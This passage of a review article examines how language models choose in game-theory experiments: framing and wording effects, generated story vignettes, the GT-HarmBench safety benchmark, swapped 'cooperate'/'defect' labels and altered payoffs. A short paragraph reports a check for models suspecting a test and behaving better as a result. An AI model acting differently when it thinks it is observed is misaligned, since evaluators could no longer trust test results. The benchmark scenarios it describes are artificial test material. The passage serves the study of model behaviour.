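The largest later comparison, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), tested 82 models from eleven families on two descriptions of the same vote. Anyone who chooses option A survives, while anyone who chooses B survives only if enough others choose it too. The first description states that A is safe and that B can be fatal. The second leaves the model to infer that A is safe, and adds that everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each description twenty times, without contact with other models.

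The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials under the first wording and 68.8 per cent under the second. Every family shifted toward B, though DeepSeek's rise from 25 to 35 per cent was small enough to be due to chance. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The GPT models went from 9 to 71 per cent and Gemini from 0 to 38. The Claude models went from 0 to 71 per cent, but they gave no usable answer in more than a quarter of all trials.

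Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, which is debatable. Everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, so the vote lacks the conflict of a prisoner's dilemma. The two wordings also differ in small ways beyond emphasis, since only the first specifies that every living human is voting and covers an exact tie. Still, a player who cares only about survival has no reason to choose B under either wording.

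Some of the effect may come from answering without thinking first. Between the two wordings, the share choosing B rose from 5 to 81 per cent without visible thinking and from 0.3 to 25 per cent with it. This comparison is exploratory, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but reasoning would help a model notice that A is safe under the second wording too. The comparison also suggests a weakness in the 2023 experiment, which required the models to answer with one letter.

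Other experiments found smaller effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote a public goods game as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens in both versions, but the share of free riders for OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent with the new story. In Nanni's repeated games based on the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 30 per cent of rounds when the setting was a police interrogation, 35 per cent when it was a business investment and 40 per cent when it was a strategic game.

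Models also differ widely in how often they cooperate when the wording stays the same. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers with neutral option letters in randomized order. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive generations. The size of a framing effect depends partly on how often a model already cooperates, since a friendly story can raise cooperation far more in a model that almost always defects than in one that almost always cooperates.

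## Stories in place of a payoff table: generated vignettes and GT-HarmBench

Lorè and Heydari included the payoffs with every story, which gave the models numbers to compare and a strong hint that they were playing a game. Real decisions rarely come with a payoff table. Two later experiments left the numbers out and described the consequences of each choice in words. Both used a language model to write the stories, which gave the researchers a thousand or more situations instead of five. But a story without numbers may not describe the game the researchers intended.

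### Six thousand vignettes

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) adapts the factorial survey, a social science method. Researchers write short descriptions of a situation, called vignettes, and systematically vary a few features to see which ones affect people's answers. Robinson and Burden used ten topics, set each in a real or imaginary world, and made the other player an ally, an enemy or neutral, which gave 60 combinations. For each combination, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 stories based on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

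The researchers told Llama to make each player's outcome depend on both choices without stating the payoffs. In real-world stories, the characters had to be actual people who could plausibly have dealt with each other. Llama wrote ten stories at a time because it had begun to repeat characters and plots in larger batches. Before each new batch, it received one-line summaries of the earlier stories and instructions to write something different.

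Three models then read the stories, chose Decision A or Decision B and justified the choice. They were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama itself, all now superseded. The instructions told them to ignore any future dealings between the players. Each model saw every story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once with it as option B. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated:

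| Topic | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 70 | 74 | 75 |
| Politics | 71 | 64 | 63 |
| Business | 67 | 63 | 54 |
| Global politics, 20th century | 59 | 57 | 48 |
| US politics in 2020 | 55 | 56 | 49 |
| International business | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Social events | 66 | 48 | 45 |
| Global politics, 5th century | 58 | 50 | 41 |
| Sporting events | 50 | 44 | 26 |
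| US business | 43 | 38 | 30 |

Cooperation also varied with the partner. GPT-4o cooperated with 72 per cent of allies, 61 per cent of neutral partners and 44 per cent of enemies. Llama's figures were 54, 49 and 40 per cent.

Setting the stories in an imaginary world instead of the real one made almost no difference to cooperation on average, but a large difference for some combinations of partner and topic. When the partner was an ally and the topic was fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated in 98 per cent of the real-world stories and 37 per cent of the imaginary ones. The other two models showed a similar drop. However, Llama wrote a separate set of 100 stories for each world, so the options and their consequences changed along with the setting, and any of those changes could have caused the drop.

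Swapping the options is a cleaner test because the story stayed the same. The swap changed 15 per cent of Claude's and Llama's decisions and 21 per cent of GPT-4o's. The models usually cooperated less when cooperation came second. The effect was mostly small, but in five combinations it lowered GPT-4o's cooperation rate by more than 30 percentage points. Since the letter and the position changed together, the models may have preferred either the letter A or the first option, neither of which is related to the payoffs.

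Robinson and Burden also predicted each decision from only four variables: topic, partner, world and option order. Their statistical model correctly predicted 74 per cent of Llama's decisions, 71 per cent of Claude's and 70 per cent of GPT-4o's. Always guessing each model's more common choice would have been correct about 53, 55 and 59 per cent of the time, respectively. A second predictor, which used a numerical summary of the whole story instead, reached 82 per cent for Llama. That figure may be too high, because a random split of the data could put one copy of a story in the training set and another in the test set.

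Much of the unexplained variation probably comes from the stories, including how attractive each option sounds. The researchers suspect that randomness limits how predictable the models' choices are, but they ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of that randomness.

The models often recognized the game. Depending on the model, between 16.5 and 70.5 per cent of the justifications mentioned the prisoner's dilemma or game theory. A model's choices varied as much from story to story when it named the dilemma as when it did not, and its overall cooperation rate differed only slightly. So recognizing the game did not lead the models to one textbook answer. The comparison is rough, because a model can recognize a game without mentioning it.

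### A loan policy that may not be a dilemma

These results apply to the prisoner's dilemma only if the stories describe one. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues count a reframed game as the same game only if every payoff is unchanged. A story without numbers cannot meet that standard, but it can preserve the order of the payoffs, which is enough to define a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The example that Robinson and Burden chose for their main text doesn't clearly preserve even the order. The model plays Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The IMF and the World Bank are both helping developing countries, and each can attach strict conditions to its loans or offer flexible terms. Lending on strict terms is meant to be the cooperative choice. Georgieva faces these outcomes:

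| Payoff | Choices | Result for the IMF |
|---|---|---|
| R | Both strict | Moderate success in promoting economic stability, and a sense of accomplishment |
| T | IMF flexible, World Bank strict | A short-term gain in influence |
| S | IMF strict, World Bank flexible | Frustration, and concern about whether the strategy works |
| P | Both flexible | Serious difficulty reaching its goals, a strained partnership and limited progress |

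In a prisoner's dilemma, Georgieva would have to prefer T, a brief gain in influence, to R, moderate success at economic stability. But an organization that wants economic stability could easily prefer R. She would also have to prefer P, a strained partnership with limited progress, to S, frustration, although P sounds at least as bad. A reader who reverses both preferences is in a harmony game and should choose strict terms. Reversing only the first makes the game a Stag Hunt, and reversing only the second makes it Snowdrift. A model that cooperates here may therefore have weighed the consequences well.

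Other printed examples have similar faults. In one, the Roman emperor Theodosius II and the Persian king Bahram V each invest in their armies or their economies. Both empires get "moderate growth" whether both arm or both invest in their economies, so it is unclear what they lose by failing to cooperate. In another, Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven, then the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden, each decide whether to endorse a candidate in the American election. The story omits Ardern's result if she stays neutral while Löfven endorses a candidate, so the reader cannot compare T with R. A story about Apple and Google preserves the payoff order, but only because, contrary to its instructions, Llama printed the payoffs as happiness levels of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

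Robinson and Burden do not report checking how common such faults are among the 6,000 stories, and the few printed stories are too small a sample to tell. The faults may also be more common in some topics than in others, since it is easier to describe a firm that profits by cheating its partner than to invent a similar temptation for two allied prime ministers. Some of the differences between topics may therefore arise because the stories describe different games.

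Stating the payoffs inside the story would remove the doubt. *TMGBench* (2024) used GPT-4o to turn payoff tables into stories with the numbers in brackets, and a person checked the drafts for contradictions. In one story, the owner of a coffee shop keeps her prices steady while a large chain stays out of her neighbourhood, and she "struggles to compete (1)". A reader can tell from the numbers how good each outcome is, but also that the story is a game.

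### GT-HarmBench with and without the numbers

*GT-HarmBench* tested the same situations with and without numbers. It started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 ways artificial intelligence could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks that involve several parties with their own interests, and decided which of six games each risk could illustrate. It then wrote a story for each pairing of risk and game, told once from each player's point of view, and graded the results for realism and fit. The researchers kept 1,535 of the 1,816 stories.

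Of these, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas. The rest include Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (called Chicken) and 28 harmony games (called No Conflict). In the two remaining games, players mainly need to choose the same option. In a typical dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision.

Fifteen models, most from 2025, played both sides of every game without seeing the other side's choice. Across all six games, 61 per cent of the pairs of choices produced the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

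Both parties in a dilemma face the same incentives, so a model that responds only to incentives should make the same choice as either party. GPT-5.1 cooperated as both parties in 44 per cent of the dilemmas and defected as both in 27 per cent. In most of the remaining 29 per cent, it must have cooperated as one party and defected as the other. Chance probably explains only some of these mismatches. When the researchers ran a sample of stories from all six games five times each, about 91 per cent of GPT-5.1's results matched the most common result for the same story.

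The researchers then added the payoffs to the stories. Across the dilemma and Snowdrift, this raised the share of paired choices that formed a Nash equilibrium by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share with the highest total payoff by 10.6 points. Most of the change came from a few models. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B reached the highest total 15 to 30 percentage points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

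A third version removed the story and left only a payoff table with "Action A" and "Action B". Both sides then defected in 91 per cent of the dilemmas, averaged over the 14 models still available. The results table shows ten of these models. Its last two columns come from adding the reported changes to the results for the stories, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Dilemma as a story: both cooperate (%) | Dilemma as bare payoffs: both defect (%) | Harmony game as bare payoffs: both cooperate (%) |
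|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 50 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 30 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 93 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The models differ far more in the stories than in the bare games. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast behave identically when given only payoff tables, but almost exactly opposite to each other in stories about defence ministers and rival companies. This difference would not show up in tests that use only payoff tables.

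Option order also had an effect here. In the game where two players need only match each other's choice, with the payoffs shown, shuffling the options lowered the models' scores by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o fell from 69 to 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-5.1 lost only 3 points. This is weaker evidence of bias than the swaps in Robinson and Burden's experiment, because two players who must match without talking can sensibly choose whatever comes first, provided they see the same list. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have no such reason to prefer the first option.

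To find out why the models chose as they did, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort 12,255 pieces of written reasoning from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2 by the kind of argument they contained. Arguments about maximizing one's own payoff were 27 points less common when the outcome was best for both players together, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common. But these figures pool four models that behaved differently. Opus cooperated in nearly every dilemma and appealed to total welfare more than the others, while DeepSeek defected in most. The association could therefore come largely from differences between models, and it does not show that a welfare argument makes any one of them cooperate.

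A model might also behave better because it suspects a test. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for signs of this in 2,666 pieces of reasoning from ten models and flagged nine, or 0.34 per cent. It could read only a summary of the reasoning for five of the models, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down. A model can also recognize a game without suspecting a test. In a published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 begins by calling the situation a classic coordination game.

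### Thirty stories and two readers

The stories in *GT-HarmBench* preserve the order of the payoffs better than the vignettes do, at least in the published examples. A reader can recover the whole order from the defence minister's story. The minister calls being the only one to accept limits "by far my worst case" and being the only one to accelerate "my best outcome". If both accelerate, both are worse off than if both had accepted limits, but each is less vulnerable than if only the other had accelerated.

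The formal checks do not show that the stories match their payoffs. A computer program confirmed that 1,530 of the 1,535 games had payoffs in the right order, including all 490 dilemmas, but it tested only the numbers stored with each story, not the text. A model given only the story does not receive those numbers. GPT-5.1 graded the text, but it had also written it and was one of the models tested.

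Two members of the research team read 30 stories without the numbers and decided which of the six games each one described. They gave the same label to 26, but this doesn't show how often their labels matched the intended ones, which matters more here. They also knew the six possible games in advance. Only five of the 30 stories were meant to be prisoner's dilemmas.

Even a carefully written story may not fully rank the outcomes. In one story, two companies decide whether to restrict political manipulation on their AI platforms. One company's policy chief describes loosening the rules alone as "clearly my best commercial outcome". That ranking covers only commercial results, and the chief also expects more reputational damage and more trouble with regulators. A reader who gives those risks enough weight will prefer that both companies restrict manipulation.

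### People outside the payoff table

A story can rank the two players' outcomes correctly and still change the problem by bringing in other people. In one *GT-HarmBench* story, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals. Each can either explain every risk to the patients or play down the side effects and pressure them to sign up. The narrator ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with being the only one to cut corners as the most tempting. But the ranking concerns the psychiatrists' careers, and the patients affected by their choices are not players in the game.

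Suppose the career payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each psychiatrist who cuts corners harms some patients. A model that cares about those patients might count the harm as *x* points for each psychiatrist who does it. The outcomes are then worth:

- 5 − *x* for cutting corners alone
- 3 if both are careful
- 1 − 2*x* if both cut corners
- −*x* for being careful alone

If the colleague is careful, being careful is better when *x* is above 2, and if the colleague cuts corners, the threshold drops to 1. The model is therefore playing Snowdrift when *x* is between 1 and 2. When *x* is above 2, it is playing a harmony game and should always be careful. It has understood the story and its incentives, and has also given weight to people whom the payoff table leaves out.

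Many of the published stories work this way, with workers who may lose their jobs, voters whom a campaign may manipulate, and people who may die if dangerous weapons spread. In the IMF vignette, the borrowing countries have a stake in the terms of the loans. *GT-HarmBench* reports choosing its examples because they should present the models with a clear moral choice, whatever the selfish gain. That is reasonable for a safety test, but it makes cooperation in these stories poor evidence that a model failed to notice the dominant action.

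The researchers also describe the models' task as giving advice on someone else's behalf, which is a different role from a player's. A chatbot adviser may have reason to discourage a psychiatrist from pressuring patients, even if the pressure would help the psychiatrist's career, because developers train chatbots not to help users harm other people.

The researchers suggest that adding numbers made the models reason in a more self-interested way. But the numbers may also have changed what the models thought they were deciding. A reader who sees the psychiatrist's options valued at 5, 3, 1 and 0 may assume that those figures already account for everything that matters, including the patients. The bare table leaves the patients out. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of the story dilemmas and in none of the bare ones, which fits a model that cares about the people in the stories. It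 fits less well with a model that generally tries to maximize the two players' total points, because mutual cooperation gives the highest total in all 490 bare dilemmas.

Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, propose selective robustness as a standard for such cases, meaning that a model should respond when something relevant to the decision changes and ignore rewording. In their experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each managed emergency supplies for one hospital and could send a batch to another hospital or keep it. A table always gave the payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one version, a shared regional arrangement covered both hospitals, and in the other, each hospital had its own arrangement.

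When the prompt also explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, Sol's probability of sending the supplies was 78 to 93 per cent under the regional arrangement and at most 0.1 per cent under the local one. The payoff table was identical in both cases, but a manager in a shared network may well have duties to both hospitals. The prompt also said that similar decisions might arise later, so even a selfish manager could have had a reason to cooperate.

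Terra's behaviour is harder to justify. In one local version, its probability of sending the supplies was below 1 per cent in three formats and about 90 per cent in a fourth, which only paraphrased the same facts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, they gave GPT-5.2 the same description of its character in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table, and its cooperation rate changed by up to 76 percentage points. The same change moved another leading model's rate by only one point. A new layout adds no patients or duties, so concern for other people cannot explain the difference.

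### Two explanations for defecting on bare payoffs

When given only numbers, most of the models defected in every dilemma. They may have worked out the answer, which takes two comparisons that a bare table makes easy. But textbooks also introduce the prisoner's dilemma with a table of two unnamed actions, so this format may be the strongest possible cue for the textbook answer. Adding numbers to a story would both make the comparisons easier and strengthen the cue, so the smaller rise in defection in that case fits either explanation.

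Llama 3.2 3B probably did neither. With bare payoffs, it defected in every dilemma, which is consistent with perfect reasoning, but it also chose the worse action in every harmony game and almost never reached the best outcome in Stag Hunt. A model that always picked the second action would produce much the same results. In a separate test, Llama identified the type of game only 11 per cent of the time.

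The stronger models used the payoffs. Claude 4.5 Opus defected in every bare dilemma but cooperated on both sides in more than 90% of Snowdrift games. The two games differ only in the order of P and S, so the model must have responded to that order. If it had simply picked the action with the highest possible payoff, as GPT-4 may have done in Lorè and Heydari's experiment, it would have defected in both games. The payoffs also varied between dilemmas, so the models could not have relied on remembering 5, 3, 1 and 0.

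A model can still read the payoffs without working out the best action from them. It might recognize the game from how the payoffs are ranked, then recall the usual advice to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and avoid a crash in Chicken. Several models recognize these games well, and GPT-5.1 identified the type correctly 96.5 per cent of the time. On these tables, a model that recalls the advice would make the same choices as one that checks for a dominant action.

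The 28 harmony games come closest to testing this, and 13 of the 14 models cooperated in at least 96 per cent of them, so those models do not simply defect whenever a payoff table appears. But in a harmony game, one pair of choices gives both players their highest payoff. A model can find that pair and choose correctly without checking what it should do if the other player defects.

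## Swapping what "cooperate" and "defect" mean

The bare tables in *GT-HarmBench* called the options "Action A" and "Action B", so the models could base their choices only on the payoffs. A harsher test keeps the words "cooperate" and "defect" but swaps their meanings. A model should then change its answer if it relies on the payoffs and keep it if it relies on the words.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, two models from 2024. Each played the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, so lower numbers are better. This is the standard version, with player A's years first:

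| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

And this is the swapped version:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second table describes the same game with the two words exchanged. A prisoner who picks "cooperate" rather than "defect" serves 3 years instead of 5 if the other picks "cooperate", and none instead of 1 if the other picks "defect". So "cooperate" is now the dominant, selfish action, and the pair do best if both pick "defect". This is still a prisoner's dilemma, unlike Bin Tareaf's variant, in which the act of cooperating is itself dominant.

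### Reading the two versions together

If a model always picks "cooperate" in the swapped version, it could be following the word or the payoffs, because a selfish player who read the payoffs would make the same choice. But that player would pick "defect" in the standard version. The two versions differ only in their wording, so a model that picks "cooperate" in both makes the generous choice in the standard version and the selfish choice in the swapped one, with only the word in common.

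One can put the comparison into a single score by taking the rate of choosing "defect" in the swapped version and subtracting the rate in the standard version:

| Player | Standard | Swapped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, whatever the action is called | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Always takes the dominant action | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always picks the word "cooperate" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the word "defect" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
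| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A model that consistently cooperates and one that consistently maximizes its own payoff both respond to the payoffs, but they score at opposite ends of the scale. A score of 0 is ambiguous, though the two rates behind it can help. A model that follows a word has rates of 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, while a random player has rates of 0.5 and 0.5. But a model that plays selfishly in half its runs and generously in the other half has the same rates as a random player, and more runs would not distinguish the two.

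A score of +1 does not rule out recall either. A model could use the payoffs to work out which action is cooperative, then choose it because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. Ong's prompts said that the game would continue but not for how long, so opening with cooperation is reasonable, though neither end of the scale is the only right answer.

### Three descriptions of one game

Ong wrote the prompt in three ways. The first named the game as an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The second called it only a game, but kept the prisoners, their sentences and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars, with X in place of "cooperate" and Y in place of "defect". The models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step, 20 times for each combination. The table gives the rate of choosing "defect" (or Y) in the standard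 version, then in the swapped version, with the score in brackets:

| | Game named | Name withheld | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.00, 0.00 (0) | 0.00, 0.35 (+0.35) | 0.05, 1.00 (+0.95) |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0.00, 0.00 (0) | 0.00, 0.70 (+0.70) | 0.25, 0.70 (+0.45) |
| Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | 0.00, 0.00 (0) | 0.10, 0.15 (+0.05) | 0.11, 0.75 (+0.64) |
| Mistral-Nemo, without reasoning | 0.00, 0.00 (0) | 0.00, 0.00 (0) | 0.00, 0.90 (+0.90) |

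When the prompt named the game, neither model chose "defect" once in 160 runs. This rules out random play, so the models were following the word. In the reasoning that Ong prints for the swapped version, both models plan to play tit-for-tat and therefore open with "cooperate", although tit-for-tat under the swapped payoff table would open with "defect".

The first and second prompts differ by a single phrase, so comparing them is the cleanest test in the experiment. Without the name and without reasoning, GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70 per cent of the swapped games but still never defected in the standard games. An experimenter who used only the standard payoffs would have concluded that the name made no difference to GPT-4o. Mistral-Nemo hardly adapted.

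GPT-4o adapted less here when it reasoned in writing, scoring +0.35 (7 of 20 runs) instead of +0.70 (14 of 20). If reasoning had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

Ong's explanation is that reasoning gave the model a chance to recognize the game and fill in its usual payoffs. In an example printed in the paper, GPT-4o calls the game a version of the prisoner's dilemma and restates half of the swapped table correctly, with 3 years each if both cooperate and 1 year each if both defect. For the other two outcomes it gives the usual payoffs, in which a lone defector goes free and a lone cooperator serves 5 years. Ong concludes that this mistake led GPT-4o to cooperate.

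GPT-4o's mistake about the payoffs cannot fully explain why it chose "cooperate". Under the payoffs it remembered, "defect" means no years in prison instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 year instead of 5 if the other defects. Defecting is also best for the pair. The game was therefore no longer a dilemma, and GPT-4o had no reason to cooperate. The textbook advice seems to have influenced its decision directly, as well as the payoffs it remembered.

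When the actions were labeled X and Y, both models responded strongly to the payoffs. In the swapped version, Y is the cooperative action, so GPT-4o's rate of 1.00 for choosing Y means it cooperated every time. Reasoning now helped GPT-4o but lowered Mistral-Nemo's score.

The printed explanations are a poor guide to the models' choices. Mistral-Nemo's explanation recommends playing at random to avoid a predictable pattern, but its choices were far from random: it chose Y in 11 per cent of standard games and 75 per cent of swapped ones. GPT-4o's explanation describes choosing Y as testing cooperation. Ong counts this as a remnant of the model's assumptions about the prisoner's dilemma. It is also evidence that GPT-4o used the payoff table, because only the payoffs showed that Y was the cooperative choice.

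### Which change made the difference

The third prompt removed the game's name, the labels and the prison story, and replaced years with dollars and "game" with "competition". Any of these changes, alone or in combination, could have helped the models.

The order of the rules is another problem. Ong made the swapped prompts by exchanging the two labels throughout the rules, so the first rule always describes what happens when both players choose the cooperative action. A model that picked the first action named in the rules would score +1 without comparing any payoffs. This tendency cannot have been strong when the prompt used "cooperate" and "defect", or the scores there would have been higher. But X and Y have no meaning that would compete with it, so it could have been stronger with those labels. Shuffling the rules would have shown whether it was.

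In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed one feature at a time. Four open models played fifty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the prompt asked only for a move, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The much smaller Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

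The larger models kept cooperating without the game's name and with rescaled payoffs, but stopped when the only change was replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels. This is compatible with Ong's results, because GPT-4o also kept cooperating in the standard version without the name. The name mattered for GPT-4o when the old words were attached to the opposite actions, a condition Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not test.

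They also converted the activity at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers into a provisional choice. Through about the first three quarters of the network, this choice favoured defection. The probability of cooperating then climbed to 95 per cent near the end, before falling to 39 per cent at the last layer. By fixing the strength of one pattern of activity in a middle layer, the researchers could move the choice anywhere from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. The late rise also depended on the words "cooperate" and "defect". This is stronger evidence than a change in cooperation rates alone, but it does not show how the model acquired the association.

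These models still played poorly when the labels were neutral. In 48 games with random payoffs, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17 per cent, Llama-3-8B in 8 per cent and Llama-3-70B in none. Ong recommends symbolic, neutral task descriptions because they prevent unwanted assumptions. They may do that, but the model still has to work out how to play the game.

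Step-by-step reasoning had a different effect here than in Ong's second prompt. In the named game, it moved Llama-3-70B from always cooperating to almost always defecting, and the two Qwen models made most of the same shift. But with standard payoffs, a model can arrive at "defect" by comparing the numbers, recalling the textbook or repeating the equilibrium from the prompt, whereas these methods give different answers in Ong's swapped table.

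### Stag Hunt labels and Stag Hunt payoffs

Georgousis and colleagues varied labels and payoffs separately. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. DeepSeek R1 reasons at length before it answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 played both with and without such reasoning. Each model played sixteen rounds against copies of itself and against four simple programs. The prompt included an instruction to maximize points but not the name of the game.

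The researchers tested the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1 first with the usual labels and then with "stag" and "hare". They did the same with Stag Hunt payoffs, which swap the top two values so that mutual cooperation pays 6 and defecting against a cooperator pays 4.

The appendix appears to mix up the captions of its results. Two players who cooperate for sixteen rounds earn 64 points each with the dilemma's payoffs and 96 with the Stag Hunt's. Yet scores reach 96 in the results captioned as a change of labels alone, and only 64 in those captioned as a change of both labels and payoffs. The payoffs show which results actually come from the label-only variant, but not which labels each of the two Stag Hunt variants used.

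The table below does this for matches between copies. It gives the approximate percentage of cooperative moves, averaged over three styles of prompt for each player:

| Model | Dilemma payoffs, usual labels | Dilemma payoffs, stag and hare | Stag Hunt payoffs, two sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 / 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 98 | 100 / 100 |
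| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 100 | 92 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral Large | 86 | 57 | 93 / 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 18 | 64 / 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 12 | 7 | 72 / 67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 8 | 16 / 17 |

The Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models and Llama 3.3 often earned the full 96 points in the Stag Hunt, so Georgousis and colleagues credit them with recognizing the new incentives. But these models had already cooperated in every round of the ordinary dilemma. They earned more because the payoff for mutual cooperation rose from 4 to 6, and a program that always cooperated would have earned the same.

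The results for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking are much better evidence of sensitivity to payoffs. It cooperated in about 10 per cent of rounds with the dilemma's payoffs and about 70 per cent with the Stag Hunt's, and changing the labels made little difference in either game. Individual Stag Hunt matches varied widely, as expected in a game with two equilibria. Some pairs scored near the maximum of 96 points and others near the 32 that two constant defectors would earn.

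DeepSeek R1 hardly changed its play, but this doesn't show that it failed to notice the new payoffs. As in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better only when the chance that the partner cooperates is above one third. DeepSeek's partner was a copy that cooperated about one time in six, so defecting was the better reply. A Stag Hunt cannot distinguish a cautious player from one that is still playing the dilemma, but a game in which cooperation is dominant could.

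Mistral Large shows the clearest sensitivity to labels. Its cooperation fell from 86 to 57 per cent when "stag" and "hare" replaced the usual labels, though the payoffs stayed the same. Its cooperation differs by a similar amount between the two Stag Hunt variants. For the other models, the label change is a weak test, because "stag" is the cooperative action in the Stag Hunt just as "cooperate" is in the dilemma. A model that followed the words' associations would behave much like one that always cooperated. Ong's swap is a better test because it makes the word's usual meaning conflict with the payoffs.

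The matches against programs help in one case, where the program alternated between cooperating and defecting regardless of what the model did. The dominant action was therefore best in every round and earned 64 points in total. In the ordinary dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged 60 to 64 points against this program, depending on the prompt, and DeepSeek R1 averaged 61 to 64. Llama 3.3 averaged only 52 to 56. With "stag" and "hare" as labels, the two reasoning models still averaged 59 to 64.

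Other comparisons between the dilemma and the Stag Hunt are less useful because at least one program changed its behaviour too. This program always defected in the dilemma, but it can't have done so in the Stag Hunt, because the models typically earned around 40 to 50 points against it and nobody could earn more than 32 against a constant defector. When the models cooperated more, they may have been responding to a more cooperative opponent.

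### Rock-paper-scissors with the wrong winners

In standard rock-paper-scissors, the winner gains a point and the loser loses one, and the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues first reversed the winners, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. A player who expects rock should now play scissors, but one who relies on memory of the usual rules would play paper and lose.

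In a second variant the usual winners returned, but paper's win over rock was worth 3 points instead of 1. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the average payoffs are:

- *s* − 3*p* for rock
- 3*r* − *s* for paper
- *p* − *r* for scissors

At equilibrium all three must equal zero, which gives one fifth rock, one fifth paper and three fifths scissors. The equilibrium favours scissors, the only move that plays no part in the 3-point outcome, because scissors beats an opponent tempted by paper. Georgousis and colleagues instead describe the task as shifting toward the moves with higher rewards. Someone who kept playing each move a third of the time would lose an average of 16 points over the 24 rounds to an opponent who always played paper.

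The Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models handled the reversed winners well. Mistral Large became slower and more erratic, and so did DeepSeek R1 to a lesser extent. The models had more difficulty with the 3-point win. The stronger models earned more against predictable programs, but many models still played each move about a third of the time.

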